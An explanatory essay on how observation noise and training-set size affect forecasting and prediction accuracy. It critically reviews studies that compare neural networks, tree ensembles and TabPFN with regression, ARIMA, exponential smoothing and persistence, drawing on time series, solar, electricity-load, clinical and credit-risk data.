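A coefficient of 0.45 is wrong for a psychologist who wants to know how long a mood lasts, and Schuurman and colleagues wrote their paper to correct such errors. But it is the right weight for a forecaster who has only the last recorded value, because on average half of that value's distance from the mean is measurement error that will not recur. At longer horizons, a program that feeds each forecast back in as the next input gives the last recorded value too little weight. It multiplies by 0.45 at every step, so the weight after five steps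 is 0.02, while the correct weight is half of $0.9^5$, or 0.30. Training directly on five-step targets avoids this mistake.

Observation noise also makes older values useful, because averaging over several values cancels some of the error. Without noise, the last value contains all the past information useful for predicting the next one. The best rule in this example gives the latest value a weight of 0.27 and makes each earlier weight 37% smaller than the one after it (0.17, 0.11 and so on). This rule predicts 28% of the variance, compared with 20% for the last value alone. An AR model with five lags can capture nearly all of that gain, but it has five coefficients to estimate instead of one. By the crossover formula for two fitted models, it needs about 36 examples to overtake the one-lag model, and the shop's 36 months supply only 31.

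An AR(1) process with observation noise is equivalent to an ARMA(1,1) model, which uses the last value and the last forecast error as inputs. This model produces the same declining weights from only two coefficients. By the same formula, its crossover comes at about eight examples, though the formula is rough at such short lengths. In simulations by Schuurman and colleagues, a model with an explicit term for measurement error recovered the true coefficients better overall than ARMA(1,1) did. For samples as small as psychologists usually have, they recommend Bayesian estimation, which can also draw on prior information.

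### Simple methods need more data too

Persistence requires no estimation, but it copies all the measurement error in the last value into the forecast. In the example without observation noise, its expected squared error is 0.20 when the variance of $x_t$ is 1, close to the best possible 0.19. With observation noise, its error is 2.2, compared with 2.0 for forecasting the mean and 1.44 for the best rule. Persistence alone would therefore be far too easy a benchmark for a flexible model in the noisy case.

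Exponential smoothing deals with observation noise by averaging. It is the best method for the local-level model, in which the true level follows a random walk and each record of it contains an error:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \omega_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

Let $q$ be the variance of the level shocks $\eta_t$ divided by the variance of the observation noise $\omega_t$. The best smoothing weight is then

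$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}.$$

| $q$ | Best weight $\alpha$ | Recent values that carry 95% of the weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 30 |

If the shop's sales followed this model with $q = 1$, four months of data would be nearly enough for a forecast, provided the owner knew $\alpha$. With $q = 0.01$, it would take two and a half years. After twelve months, the starting level would still have 30% of the weight, so a poor guess at that level would still distort the forecast.

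More observation noise lowers $\alpha$ and lengthens the history that the method needs, while larger level shocks raise $\alpha$ and shorten it. Observation noise lengthens the history needed by every method that averages or estimates, including those that need little data. The increase is usually larger for flexible models because they have more to estimate.

### Noise added on purpose

Engineers sometimes add noise to the inputs of a network during training to make it generalise better. Suppose a linear model with weights $w_i$ receives the inputs $x_i + \xi_i$, where each $\xi_i$ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Averaged over the added noise, the squared error on one example is

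$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_i w_i(x_i+\xi_i)\big)^2\Big] = \big(y-\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i\big)^2 + s^2\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The second term is the weight penalty of ridge regression, with $\lambda = s^2$. In 1995 the machine learning researcher Christopher Bishop extended the result to neural networks, showing that small added noise acts approximately as a penalty on the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The noise turns one example into many slightly different ones with the same target, so a network whose output changes steeply between them will miss that target most of the time.

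Measurement error in the recorded inputs shrinks coefficients in the same way. With signal and noise variances of 1, the ridge regression formula reduces a coefficient of 0.9 to 0.45, as observation noise did above. But recorded noise is a poor substitute for added noise. It also corrupts the targets, nobody can adjust its strength, and it is the same in every pass through the data, so a network can memorise it.

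Kulkarni, Pandya and Parikh, in *Dynamic Predictions from Time Series Data*, report an apparent benefit from recorded noise. They trained MLPs on 950 values of a sine wave, and each network then forecast the next 300 using its own forecasts as inputs. On the clean wave, a network with 7 hidden units failed completely, but one with 20 hidden units and 101 parameters succeeded. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the signal's, a network with 26 parameters was enough. With 28% noise, the network needed 71 parameters.

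A slope penalty could explain why some noise helped, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports only one network for each noise level, and training from different random weights might have given different results. It also describes the forecasts from the network trained with 28% noise as better than those from the network trained without noise. But when forecasts started from clean values, the noise-trained network had the larger error against the true wave, 0.0036 compared with 0.003.

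A clean sine wave follows the linear rule $x_t = 2\cos(\theta)\,x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$ exactly, where $\theta$ is the angle it advances per step, so an autoregression with two lags can forecast it perfectly without a neural network. Observation noise makes this rule much less accurate. For a slow wave, the coefficients are close to 2 and −1, so the measurement error contributes about five times its own variance to the forecast. A good forecast then has to average over a longer window.

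How much noise is tolerable also depends on the process. Kulkarni and colleagues put the limit at about 40% for the sine wave and 0.4% for a series from the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny measurement error soon spoils the forecast. The limits come from a diagnostic of the data, not from forecast errors at each noise level, but the Lorenz forecasts were also sensitive to noise. Noise of only 0.2% nearly doubled the error over the first 50 steps, from 0.048 to 0.095.

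### Small networks against regression

Some older simulations seem to contradict the argument that noise favours simple methods. In 1991 Marquez, Hill, Remus and Worthley generated data from linear, logarithmic and reciprocal functions. They compared a network of six hidden units with regression at three sample sizes (15, 30 and 60) and three noise levels. Cochrane's 2002 dissertation reviewing this literature, *The Effect of Model Formulation on the Comparative Performance*, reports that the networks outperformed regression when samples were small. Others have cited the same study as showing that networks do best when noise is high and samples are small.

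The researchers' own account is different and deserves more trust. Hill and Remus (1992), in *Neural Networks in Forecasting and Decision Making*, say that the networks came within 2% of the true regression model in mean absolute percentage error. Marquez (1992), in *Function approximation using neural networks*, gives the same figure for the linear and reciprocal data and adds that the networks had difficulty with the logarithmic data. Coming that close is impressive, but it does not mean the networks beat the true model.

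Marquez's dissertation repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 100 training samples for each condition and noise levels that gave the true regression an $R^2$ of about 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. It tested regression on independent examples rather than forecasting of a series. The errors below are percentages, measured against the noise-free values of a straight line. The network's error is listed first and the regression's second.

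| Training examples | $R^2 \approx 0.3$ | $R^2 \approx 0.6$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 11.3 / 10.3 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| 30 | 8.4 / 8.4 | 5.1 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 1.7 |
| 60 | 7.4 / 7.2 | 4.1 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 1.2 |

Regression always did at least as well as the networks, but the gap was smallest when noise was highest. With 15 examples, the networks' error was almost twice that of regression at low noise but only 9% greater at high noise, even though the networks trained on the very noisy examples had 23 parameters on average. Marquez's training method penalised large weights and pruned weak connections, which must have left those parameters with little freedom.

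The regression in that test had the correct formula, which a forecaster rarely knows. Marquez also fitted wrong formulas, and noise had a very different effect on those fits. The errors below are measured against noise-free values, using 60 examples from a reciprocal curve.

| Model | $R^2 \approx 0.3$ | $R^2 \approx 0.6$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network | 92 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| Logarithm (wrong formula) | 70 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
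| Inverse square (wrong formula) | 54 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Reciprocal (true formula) | 63 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The network beat both wrong formulas when there was little noise, because it was flexible enough to find the shape of the curve, but it lost to both at the two higher noise levels. The sample size was the same throughout, so noise alone reversed the ranking, as expected from the bias-variance argument. The inverse-square formula even beat the true formula in the noisier conditions, perhaps because percentage errors favour models that forecast too low.

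The results in *The Effect of Sample-Size and Variability of Data on the Comparative Performance* (Markham and Rakes, 1998) are harder to reconcile with that argument. The study compared a regression on one input with a network of two hidden units, using samples of 20 to 500 and error variances of 25 to 400. According to Cochrane, regression did better at low variance. With small samples, the network did better only when the variance was high, and above 100 examples the two methods soon performed similarly. The true relation was a straight line, so the network's ability to represent curves could not have helped it.

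One likely explanation is shrinkage. If training starts from small weights and stops early, the fitted curve is flatter than the least-squares line. When data are scarce and noisy, a flatter line can forecast better. Suppose a program multiplies the least-squares slope by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1. As a fraction of the variance of the target, the slope then adds

$$(1-c)^2R^2 + c^2\,\frac{1-R^2}{T}$$

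to the squared forecast error. With 20 examples and a signal share of 0.05, the best factor is 0.51, and it halves the added error from 0.048 to 0.024. With a signal share of 0.5, the best factor is 0.95, and the added error falls by only 5%. Shrinkage therefore helps most with small samples and high variance, which is where Markham and Rakes found the network ahead.

If this is right, the network did better because its training limited how closely it fitted the data, and ridge regression might have done just as well. The gain would also have been small, since halving the added error in the noisier case lowers the total forecast error by about 2%. The choice of network may also have contributed, because Markham and Rakes did a good deal of preliminary work to find the best one. The result does show that plain least squares is not always the safest choice for noisy data, even if the formula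 is correct, but not that flexible models are needed.

### Restraint matters more as noise rises

Later comparisons without neural networks support this reading. In *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Ryan Tibshirani compared ways of choosing inputs for a linear regression. Best subset selection finds the set of $k$ inputs that fits the training data most closely and estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some to zero and shrinks the rest. Hastie and his coauthors varied the ratio of signal variance to noise variance from 0.05 to 6, which corresponds to signal shares from 0.05 to 0.86. The lasso generally predicted better when the ratio was low, and best subset when it was high.

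Best subset and the lasso can select the same number of inputs, so the number of coefficients does not explain the difference between them. Best subset searches through a huge number of combinations, and the one it picks often wins partly by chance. This search raises its degrees of freedom above $k$, while the lasso's shrinkage compensates for its own search. At a high signal share, the true inputs stand out, so best subset seldom picks the wrong ones and shrinkage only adds bias. The relaxed lasso, which can undo some of the shrinkage, did about as well as the better of the two methods at both low and high signal shares.

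Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou found a similar pattern in random forests, a much more flexible method, in *Randomization as Regularization* (2020). A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training data by the values of the inputs. At each split, the algorithm chooses from a random subset of the inputs, whereas bagging, an older method, considers all of them. Mentch and Zhou showed that this restriction lowers the degrees of freedom, much as the penalty does in the lasso, and that it helps most when the signal-to-noise ratio is low. With clean data, it can do harm because it keeps good inputs out of some splits.

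Flexible models can work well on noisy data. A forest, for example, is a good method for such data even though it can represent thresholds and interactions that a linear regression can't. But flexible models need more regularisation when the data is noisier, and the right amount may be hard to find with little data.

### Recent tests on noisy series

In *SynTSBench*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 15 deep learning models on artificial series. In one experiment, they added observation noise to a clean signal and had each model forecast 96 steps from the last 96 values. They had generated the signal, so they could compare the forecasts with its true values as well as with the noisy record. They give noise levels in decibels. At 10 dB, the signal has ten times the variance of the noise (a signal share of 0.91), at 0 dB the variances are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the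 variance of the signal (a signal share of 0.09). The table gives the mean squared error against the true signal for four of the models.

| Model | No noise | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TimesNet (convolutional, looks for periods) | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.0008 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.082 |
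| N-HiTS (stacked MLPs) | 0.00004 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 1.222 |

N-HiTS was third best of the 15 models on clean data but worst at 0 dB and −10 dB, where it overfitted the noise. At −10 dB, always forecasting the signal's mean would have given an error of about 0.10 (the signal's variance), a twelfth of the error of N-HiTS. DLinear, the simplest model, came only tenth at −10 dB, behind several much more flexible networks. The winner, TimesNet, is designed to detect repeating cycles, which suits a regular signal under noise.

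These differences are hard to see when there are only noisy records to test against. At −10 dB, PatchTST's error against the true signal was three times that of TimesNet, but against the noisy values the two errors were 1.09 and 1.03. A forecaster with a short test period could easily mistake a gap that small for chance.

The ranking changed again when the noise was part of the process. On a series from an ARMA(2,2) process, with forecasts up to ten steps ahead, the mean squared error was 4.20 for ARIMA, 4.46 for the best deep model and 4.80 for the mean. Six of the 15 deep models, including TimesNet, did worse than the mean. On a random walk, none of the deep models beat persistence, and one had an error 16 times as large. ARIMA had the advantages of the correct form and more training data, since it trained on 80% of each series, whereas the deep models trained on 70% and used another 10%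 for validation. Even so, these results suggest that TimesNet did well under observation noise because its design matched the signal, not because it resists noise in general.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (Datta Gupta, 2025) compared pretrained forecasters with a linear autoregression on sums of sine waves, with noise levels from 30 dB to 2 dB. Each method used 512 values to forecast the next 64. On series that repeated many times within those 512 values, the autoregression had a mean squared error of 10.8 and the best pretrained model had 11.6. On series whose full cycle was usually far longer than the history, the errors were 13.3 and 33.3.

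On these longer cycles, the autoregression's lead was greatest when there was little noise, the opposite of what one would expect if simple methods won because of noise. This happens because a sum of $N$ sine waves exactly follows a linear rule with $2N$ lags, which an autoregression can learn almost perfectly from clean data but less accurately from noisy data. As with TimesNet, a method whose form fits the signal gains the most from clean data, however few coefficients it has.

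All three groups of results come from artificial series, but researchers can control the noise only in artificial series. *TimeSynth* (2026) argues that claims that linear models are sufficient for forecasting rest on a narrow set of real datasets, in tests that did not properly control noise or changes in the data. The results from Tan and colleagues support this, since the linear model's ranking varied with the type of signal and the type of noise.

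### A solar forecasting study

Join, Voyant and colleagues tried to test the whole argument on real data in *Short-term solar irradiance and irradiation forecasts via different time series techniques* (2014). They concluded that techniques that need little historical data forecast better than those that need a lot, especially when the data are noisy. They used solar radiation measurements that a weather station on a roof in Nancy, in north-eastern France, had recorded every minute of daylight from 2011 to 2013. They forecast the radiation one hour ahead in two forms, the average over each hour, which smooths out passing clouds, and the instantaneous value on the hour, which can change greatly if a cloud crosses the sun at that moment.

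Their own method needs no training. It estimates the current level from the last ten minutes and the slope from the last 75, and it extends the line an hour ahead:

$$\hat{x}(t+h) = \text{level}(t) + h \times \text{slope}(t).$$

They compared it with persistence, with an MLP, and with versions of both that use a clear-sky index, which is the measured radiation divided by what a physical model predicts for a cloudless sky. Scaled persistence assumes the index stays the same for the next hour, so it accounts for the sun's movement. The table gives the normalised L1 error, a scaled measure of the absolute errors.

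| Method | Hourly average | Instantaneous value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persistence | 0.337 | 0.470 |
| Scaled persistence | 0.196 | 0.345 |
| Trend extrapolation | 0.239 | 0.267 |
| MLP, 1 year of training data | 0.245 | 0.471 |
| MLP, 2 years | 0.251 | 0.415 |
| MLP, 3 years | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| MLP on clear-sky index, 1 year | 0.225 | 0.365 |
| MLP on clear-sky index, 3 years | 0.224 | 0.358 |

On hourly averages, the MLP nearly matched trend extrapolation, but it was slightly better on a squared-error measure (0.469 against 0.495). On instantaneous values, it did much worse than trend extrapolation. A second year of training data reduced the MLP's error by 12%, and a third did not help.

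The comparison was uneven, so it does not establish that noise favours data-light methods, though the result is consistent with that. The trend method used the minute-by-minute record, while the MLP received only one value per hour. When those values were instantaneous, they contained the full effect of any cloud passing on the hour, which the trend method could average away. A fair test would have given the MLP the same ten-minute and 75-minute averages, but Join and colleagues did not try this.

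The effect of extra training data also suggests that the inputs were the problem. One year has more than 4,000 daylight hours, which is plenty for a small MLP unless the signal is very weak. If the MLP had been short of examples, a third year should have helped. More history improves the estimate of the best rule for a given set of inputs, but cannot supply information they lack. The clear-sky index added information, and one year of training with it gave a lower error than three years without it.

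Scaled persistence also complicates the conclusion. It was the best method on hourly averages, and Join and colleagues classed it among those that need a lot of historical data. But it estimates nothing from past radiation at the site, because the clear-sky values come from a physical model. If we class it as data-light, the hourly results favour data-light methods more strongly than they thought. However, scaled persistence, not their own method, is then the best data-light method on hourly averages, and on instantaneous values it did only slightly better than the MLP that used the same index.

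Their testing procedure raises further doubts. For the MLPs, they reported the lowest error from seven training runs, which favours the networks and so does not explain their poor results. They also do not say clearly how they separated training data from test data. The recordings cover three years and the published forecasts are for 2013, so training on all three years would include the test year. That would also favour the MLP, but it would prevent any confident interpretation of the effect of a third year.

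The trend method scores surprisingly well on the instantaneous task. Between the hourly and the instantaneous task, the squared-error measure rose from 0.620 to 1.018 for persistence but only from 0.495 to 0.513 for trend extrapolation. Averaging removes noise from the inputs, but the instantaneous target also contains cloud effects, which no method can average away. If clouds an hour apart are unrelated, about half of the squared error they add to persistence comes from the target, so the trend method's error should have risen clearly too. Join and colleagues say their method predicts the trend and not the quick fluctuations, but they do not say whether they scored it against the raw values or a smoothed version.

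The study also covers a single site, and its title calls it preliminary. A year later, Philippe Lauret and colleagues published a broader comparison, with Voyant again a co-author. They tested neural networks and two other machine learning methods on hourly radiation from Corsica, Guadeloupe and Réunion. One hour ahead, the machine learning methods were only slightly better than a linear autoregression and scaled persistence. Their advantage grew at longer horizons and was also larger when the sky was unstable, contrary to what Join and colleagues' conclusion would suggest.

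## Comparisons in which the amount of training data varied

Join and colleagues varied their solar training data only from one year to three. Others have tested a much wider range, partly because of a dispute that began in 2018. That year, Makridakis and colleagues reported that simple statistical methods forecast better than machine learning on more than a thousand series. Cerqueira and colleagues replied in 2019 that this holds only when the training set is extremely small.

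### About a hundred months per series

The 2018 study used 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, each 81 to 126 months long and mostly from business and economics. Makridakis and colleagues trained a separate model on each series, so each network had only about a hundred examples to learn from. They compared ten machine learning methods with eight statistical ones. The table shows seven of these methods. The last column gives the mean squared error on the training months, as a percentage of the series' squared mean.

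| Method | sMAPE, 1 step ahead | MASE, 18 steps | Error on training data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice of form (ETS) | 7.12 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25 | 0.97 | 2.38 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| MLP | 8.39 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| Persistence with seasonal adjustment | 8.58 | 1.05 | 3.66 |
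| LSTM | 11.67 | – | 1.84 |

In one-step-ahead forecasts, the MLP barely beat persistence and did worse than all the other statistical methods. The LSTM, a network designed to carry information across many time steps, fitted past data better than ARIMA but forecast far worse, a clear case of overfitting. Its six hidden units imply roughly 200 to 250 weights, about twice the number of examples.

Weak regularisation may have reduced the MLP's accuracy as much as short histories did. The researchers capped its training at 500 passes but had no rule for stopping earlier if it began to overfit. The Bayesian network has the same layout but starts from assumptions about the likely size of its weights, which act much like a weight penalty. It did better than the MLP at both horizons. Because all the series had similar lengths, the study could not show how much length mattered. Makridakis and colleagues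 acknowledged this and wrote that longer series might give different results.

How the researchers prepared the data also made a large difference. The MLP's one-step error ranged from 7.96 to 11.87 depending on the transformations used, and this range was much wider than the gap between the MLP and ETS. Seasonal adjustment alone cut the error from 9.15 to 8.16, as expected, since a network with at most five monthly inputs has no input from the same month of the previous year. The researchers chose the preparation by its effect on the MLP's errors in the test months, which should have favoured the network, but its error was still higher than that of ETS.

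Over 18 months, the MLP matched simple exponential smoothing by MASE (0.96 against 0.97), and the Bayesian network beat it. By sMAPE, the MLP was clearly behind, at 12.29 against 11.26. These results are less one-sided than the claim in the study's abstract that the statistical methods dominated on both error measures and at every horizon.

The MLP made those forecasts one step at a time, with each forecast fed back in as an input. A network that produced all 18 forecasts at once did worse, with a MASE of 1.08. With five inputs, such a network has 282 weights, compared with 78 for the one-step network, and a history of 100 months provides 78 complete examples instead of 95.

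Four years later, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, returned to the same 1,045 series with newer networks trained on all the series together. The median forecast of 200 networks of four types had an average MASE of 0.86, compared with 0.88 for a combination of ARIMA and ETS. The histories were no longer than before, so having about a hundred months per series did not prevent neural networks from forecasting well.

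The margin was small, and none of the four network types beat ETS on average MASE by itself, even with 50 networks of each. Training and forecasting took about two weeks of computing for the full set of networks, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical pair. The networks also did worse than the statistical pair at short horizons, with an sMAPE of 8.55 against 7.91 one step ahead, but they did better 18 steps ahead, with 13.81 against 15.07.

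The researchers suspected that this pattern arose because the statistical methods were fitted to minimise one-step errors, while the newer networks were fitted to minimise errors over the whole horizon. They tested this with Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend. When they chose its smoothing constants to minimise the average error over 18 steps, it forecast worse at short horizons and better at long ones. The horizon at which a flexible model starts to outperform a statistical one can therefore depend on the training objective as well as the amount of data.

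### Growing the training set

Cerqueira and colleagues used learning curves, which plot a method's performance against the size of its training set. They trained each method on the first 18 values of each of 90 series from various fields and had it forecast what came next. They then repeated the test with larger training sets, up to 1,000 values. At each size they ranked the methods on every series, with 1 for the most accurate, and averaged each method's ranks.

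For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better when the training set was small, but machine learning overtook them as the training set grew. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, machine learning never overtook them, even with 1,000 observations.

The crossover formula may explain part of the difference. In an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.9$, the last value predicts 81% of the variance one step ahead but only $0.9^{36}$, or about 2%, 18 steps ahead, so the number of examples needed per coefficient to beat the mean rises from 0.23 to 43. A history that is long enough for one horizon can be too short for another. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2022 networks did relatively better at long horizons.

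The evidence for the overtaking is weaker than the headline result suggests. Ranks do not show the size of an advantage, since a method that is only slightly more accurate gets the same rank as one that halves the error. With only 90 series, chance can also reorder methods with similar average ranks, so the trend across many training lengths is more informative than any one point on the curve.

The 2019 test also included no neural network. Its machine learning group consisted of random forests, other flexible methods, and a penalised linear regression on past values, which is closely related to the autoregressive model. The study is good evidence against generalising from short series, but it does not give a crossover length for an MLP. The shop would in any case need 83 years to collect 1,000 monthly observations.

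Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2019), in *Comparison of stochastic and machine learning methods for multi-step ahead forecasting*, compared eleven statistical methods with nine machine learning methods on shorter series and concluded that the two kinds could be equally useful. They simulated 2,000 series from each of twelve linear processes, once with 100 values per series and once with 300. They also used 405 records of annual river flow, each 100 years long. They assessed the forecasts with 18 error measures.

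Several of the simulated processes are hard for any method to forecast many steps ahead, which may explain why the flexible methods tied even though the processes were linear and had no extra structure to learn. In two of the twelve, the best forecast beyond the first step is the mean. A flexible method with enough regularisation will also end up close to the mean, so a tie in such a test does not show that it would learn a complicated rule from 100 values.

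### Neural networks with two to fifteen months of electricity data

In *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025) forecast the next day's hourly electricity use for random groups of London households. They trained three neural networks (an LSTM, a newer variant of it and a transformer) on between 2 and 15 months of data, and tested them on the last three months of 2013. With less than six months of training data, all three were less accurate than a persistence forecast that repeated the load from a week earlier.

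Six months of hourly data is about 4,400 values, far more than any M3 series has. The networks were also larger, with about 5,000 weights each. The researchers tried networks with as few as 100 weights, but only with a full year of training data. A smaller network might have needed less data to beat persistence.

Longer training sets also covered more of the year, which complicates the result. The training data always ended just before October, so two months covered only August and September, and even six months contained no winter days. The test ran to the end of December, so a network trained on summer data had to extrapolate to colder and darker weather, whereas persistence used last week's load. Some of the benefit of a longer history probably came from the wider range of seasons, not from having more examples of the same kind.

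Even when a flexible model performs best, its advantage may be too small to matter. Moosbrugger and colleagues estimated that, with a year of data and 50 households, the best network's forecasts would cut the community's energy costs by 8.06%, compared with 8.01% for a nearest-neighbours forecast that averaged the 40 most similar past hours.

In some series, extra history does not reliably help. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) compared transformers trained on 6, 12 and 24 months of stock market data and found that larger training sets did not uniformly improve accuracy. A longer history adds examples, but the older ones can contain relationships that no longer hold.

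### A seasonal method that won with two years and lost with seven

Data-light methods can also overtake one another. In *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, de Alba and Mendoza forecast a calendar year's total from the months already recorded. Their method assumes that each part of the year contributes a stable share of the total. In its simplest form, the forecast is

$$\text{forecast of the year's total} = \frac{\text{total so far this year}}{\text{usual share of the year's total by this month}}.$$

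If the shop usually makes 20% of its annual sales by the end of March and has sold 2,500 units by then this year, the forecast for the full year is 12,500. Two past years can be enough to estimate the share if it is stable. In the authors' example of foreign tourists in Mexico, January accounted for 8.0% of the year's visitors in 1989 and 8.2% in 1990.

The method and ARIMA each forecast Iowa City's total residential electricity use for 1978 twelve times, once after each month of that year. The table gives the average percentage error.

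| Earlier data | Bayesian seasonal method | ARIMA |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 1.03% | 7.98% |
| 7 years | 1.16% | 0.53% |

With two years of earlier data, ARIMA was unstable. Its January forecast was off by 1.4%, but its May forecast was 19% too low and its July forecast 19% too high, even though more of the year was known by then. With seven years, it could estimate how one month's use depended on earlier months, and its error fell by more than 90%. The Bayesian method did not improve, because its simple assumption about seasonal shares left little else to estimate.

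The bias-variance argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one series and one test year. All twelve forecasts are of the same total, which was already known by December. De Alba and Mendoza say that other series gave similar results, but report no figures for them.

Bayesian statistics also contributed little to the success with two years of data. The method can combine data with prior knowledge, but the authors deliberately used priors that carried almost no information. The method worked on a short history because it assumed stable shares. If the shop had just moved half its business online, that assumption might fail, and the forecasts could be badly wrong however few quantities the method had to estimate.

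### How many patients a prediction model needs

Medical researchers have studied the same problem using patients rather than months as examples. Their models usually predict whether a patient will experience an event, such as death within six months. Patients are closer to independent examples than overlapping windows of one series, and researchers can vary the sample size widely with large medical datasets.

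Accuracy in these studies usually means the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers often express the sample size as events per variable, the number of patients who had the event divided by the number of predictors. If 22% of patients die and the model has ten predictors, 20 events per variable means 200 deaths, or about 900 patients.

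van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and a single decision tree with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. They started from three groups of patients, with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury or minor head injury. They copied each group between 6 and 20 times to create a large artificial population and generated new outcomes for it. Each of the five techniques took a turn as the source of the outcomes, so that none would always have the advantage of matching the true rule. The researchers then trained every technique on samples of increasing size.

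The study measured a technique's data hunger by how much data it needed to bring "optimism" below 0.01, where optimism is the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on the validation patients. Logistic regression mostly needed 20 to 50 events per variable for a stable AUC. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines still showed high optimism with more than 200 events per variable. The study concluded that these modern techniques may need over ten times as much data as logistic regression.

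The forests needed ten times the data to close the gap between training and validation performance, called optimism, but this doesn't mean they needed ten times the data to beat logistic regression. A random forest usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so its optimism can stay high even when it predicts new patients well. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that the forests did about as well as logistic regression on the validation data.

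The researchers split the enlarged population at random, so copies of the same patient could land in both halves. A flexible model could then learn a particular patient's risk and use it again in validation. This would raise flexible models' AUCs, so it does not explain why they seemed to need more data, but it makes their highest AUCs hard to trust. The original patient data also contained little nonlinearity, so flexible models had little to gain.

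Ten years later, Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, repeated the exercise on 16 datasets with between 70,000 and a million rows. They fitted curves of AUC against the number of rows $n$, in most cases of the form

$$\text{AUC}(n) = a n^{b} + c,$$

where $c$ is the level the curve approaches and $a$ and $b$ are negative. They then calculated how many rows each method needed to come within 0.02 of its own AUC on the full dataset. The median was 696 for logistic regression, 3,404 for random forests, 9,960 for XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far) and 12,298 for a small neural network.

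These medians keep the old ranking, but they are not crossover lengths either. Logistic regression levels off early partly because it has less to learn, and its final AUC averaged 0.028 below XGBoost's. Four of the datasets show how much this matters.

| Dataset | Final AUC, logistic regression | Final AUC, neural network | Rows for the network to come within 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast tumour | 0.682 | 0.730 | 28,424 |
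| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 0.788 | 0.823 | 53,453 |
| Hepatitis | 0.939 | 0.974 | 15,302 |
| Heart disease (CDC, 2020) | 0.810 | 0.809 | 10,510 |

On the breast tumour data, the network reached an AUC of 0.710 with 28,424 rows. Logistic regression never got above about 0.68, so the network must have overtaken it with fewer rows. The same is true of the next two datasets. On the heart disease data, the network did not overtake logistic regression even with 320,000 rows, presumably because the data had little nonlinearity.

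The study also supports the argument about noise. Its heart and cholesterol datasets each have a million rows and 13 predictors, but the heart outcome is much easier to predict, with a network AUC of 0.962 against 0.714 for cholesterol. The network needed 1,824 rows for the heart data and 180,835 for the cholesterol data, 99 times as many. Logistic regression needed about seven times as many rows for cholesterol as for heart. Noise cannot explain the whole difference, because the cholesterol data is also more nonlinear and has a rarer outcome. Across all 16 datasets, however, Silvey and Liu found that datasets with weaker predictors generally needed larger samples.

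Some of the network's apparent need for data may come from the training procedure. Silvey and Liu trained it for ten passes through the data at every sample size. Ten passes through 500 rows adjust the weights far fewer times than ten passes through 50,000, so the network may have been undertrained on the small samples. They used default settings for the other methods too. Half of their datasets were artificially enlarged versions of smaller ones.

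*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026) notes that methods for calculating sample sizes are well established for traditional statistics but not for machine learning. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026) recommends simulation. The researcher specifies a plausible population, draws samples of different sizes from it, trains the intended model on each, and checks how well it predicts. One example does this separately for plain logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, forests with shallow trees, and forests with deep trees. A forecaster could do the same with simulated series, although the answer would depend on how well the simulation matched the real process.

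### Small tables and TabPFN

The methods in these medical studies all learned their rules from the dataset at hand. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, instead learns in advance from a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst then gives it the rows with known outcomes together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. It uses the known rows as input, much as a pretrained forecaster uses the history of a new series.

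In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-3, the version released in 2026, with CatBoost, another method that builds trees in sequence, and with logistic or linear regression. One task was to predict which borrowers would default, using nine datasets cut down to between 100 and 30,000 rows. The other was to predict what fraction of a loan the lender would lose after a default, using four datasets cut down to between 100 and 4,600 rows.

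| Task and sample size | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default, 750 rows (AUC) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Default, 30,000 rows (AUC) | 0.763 | 0.754 | – |
| Loss, 130 rows ($R^2$) | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
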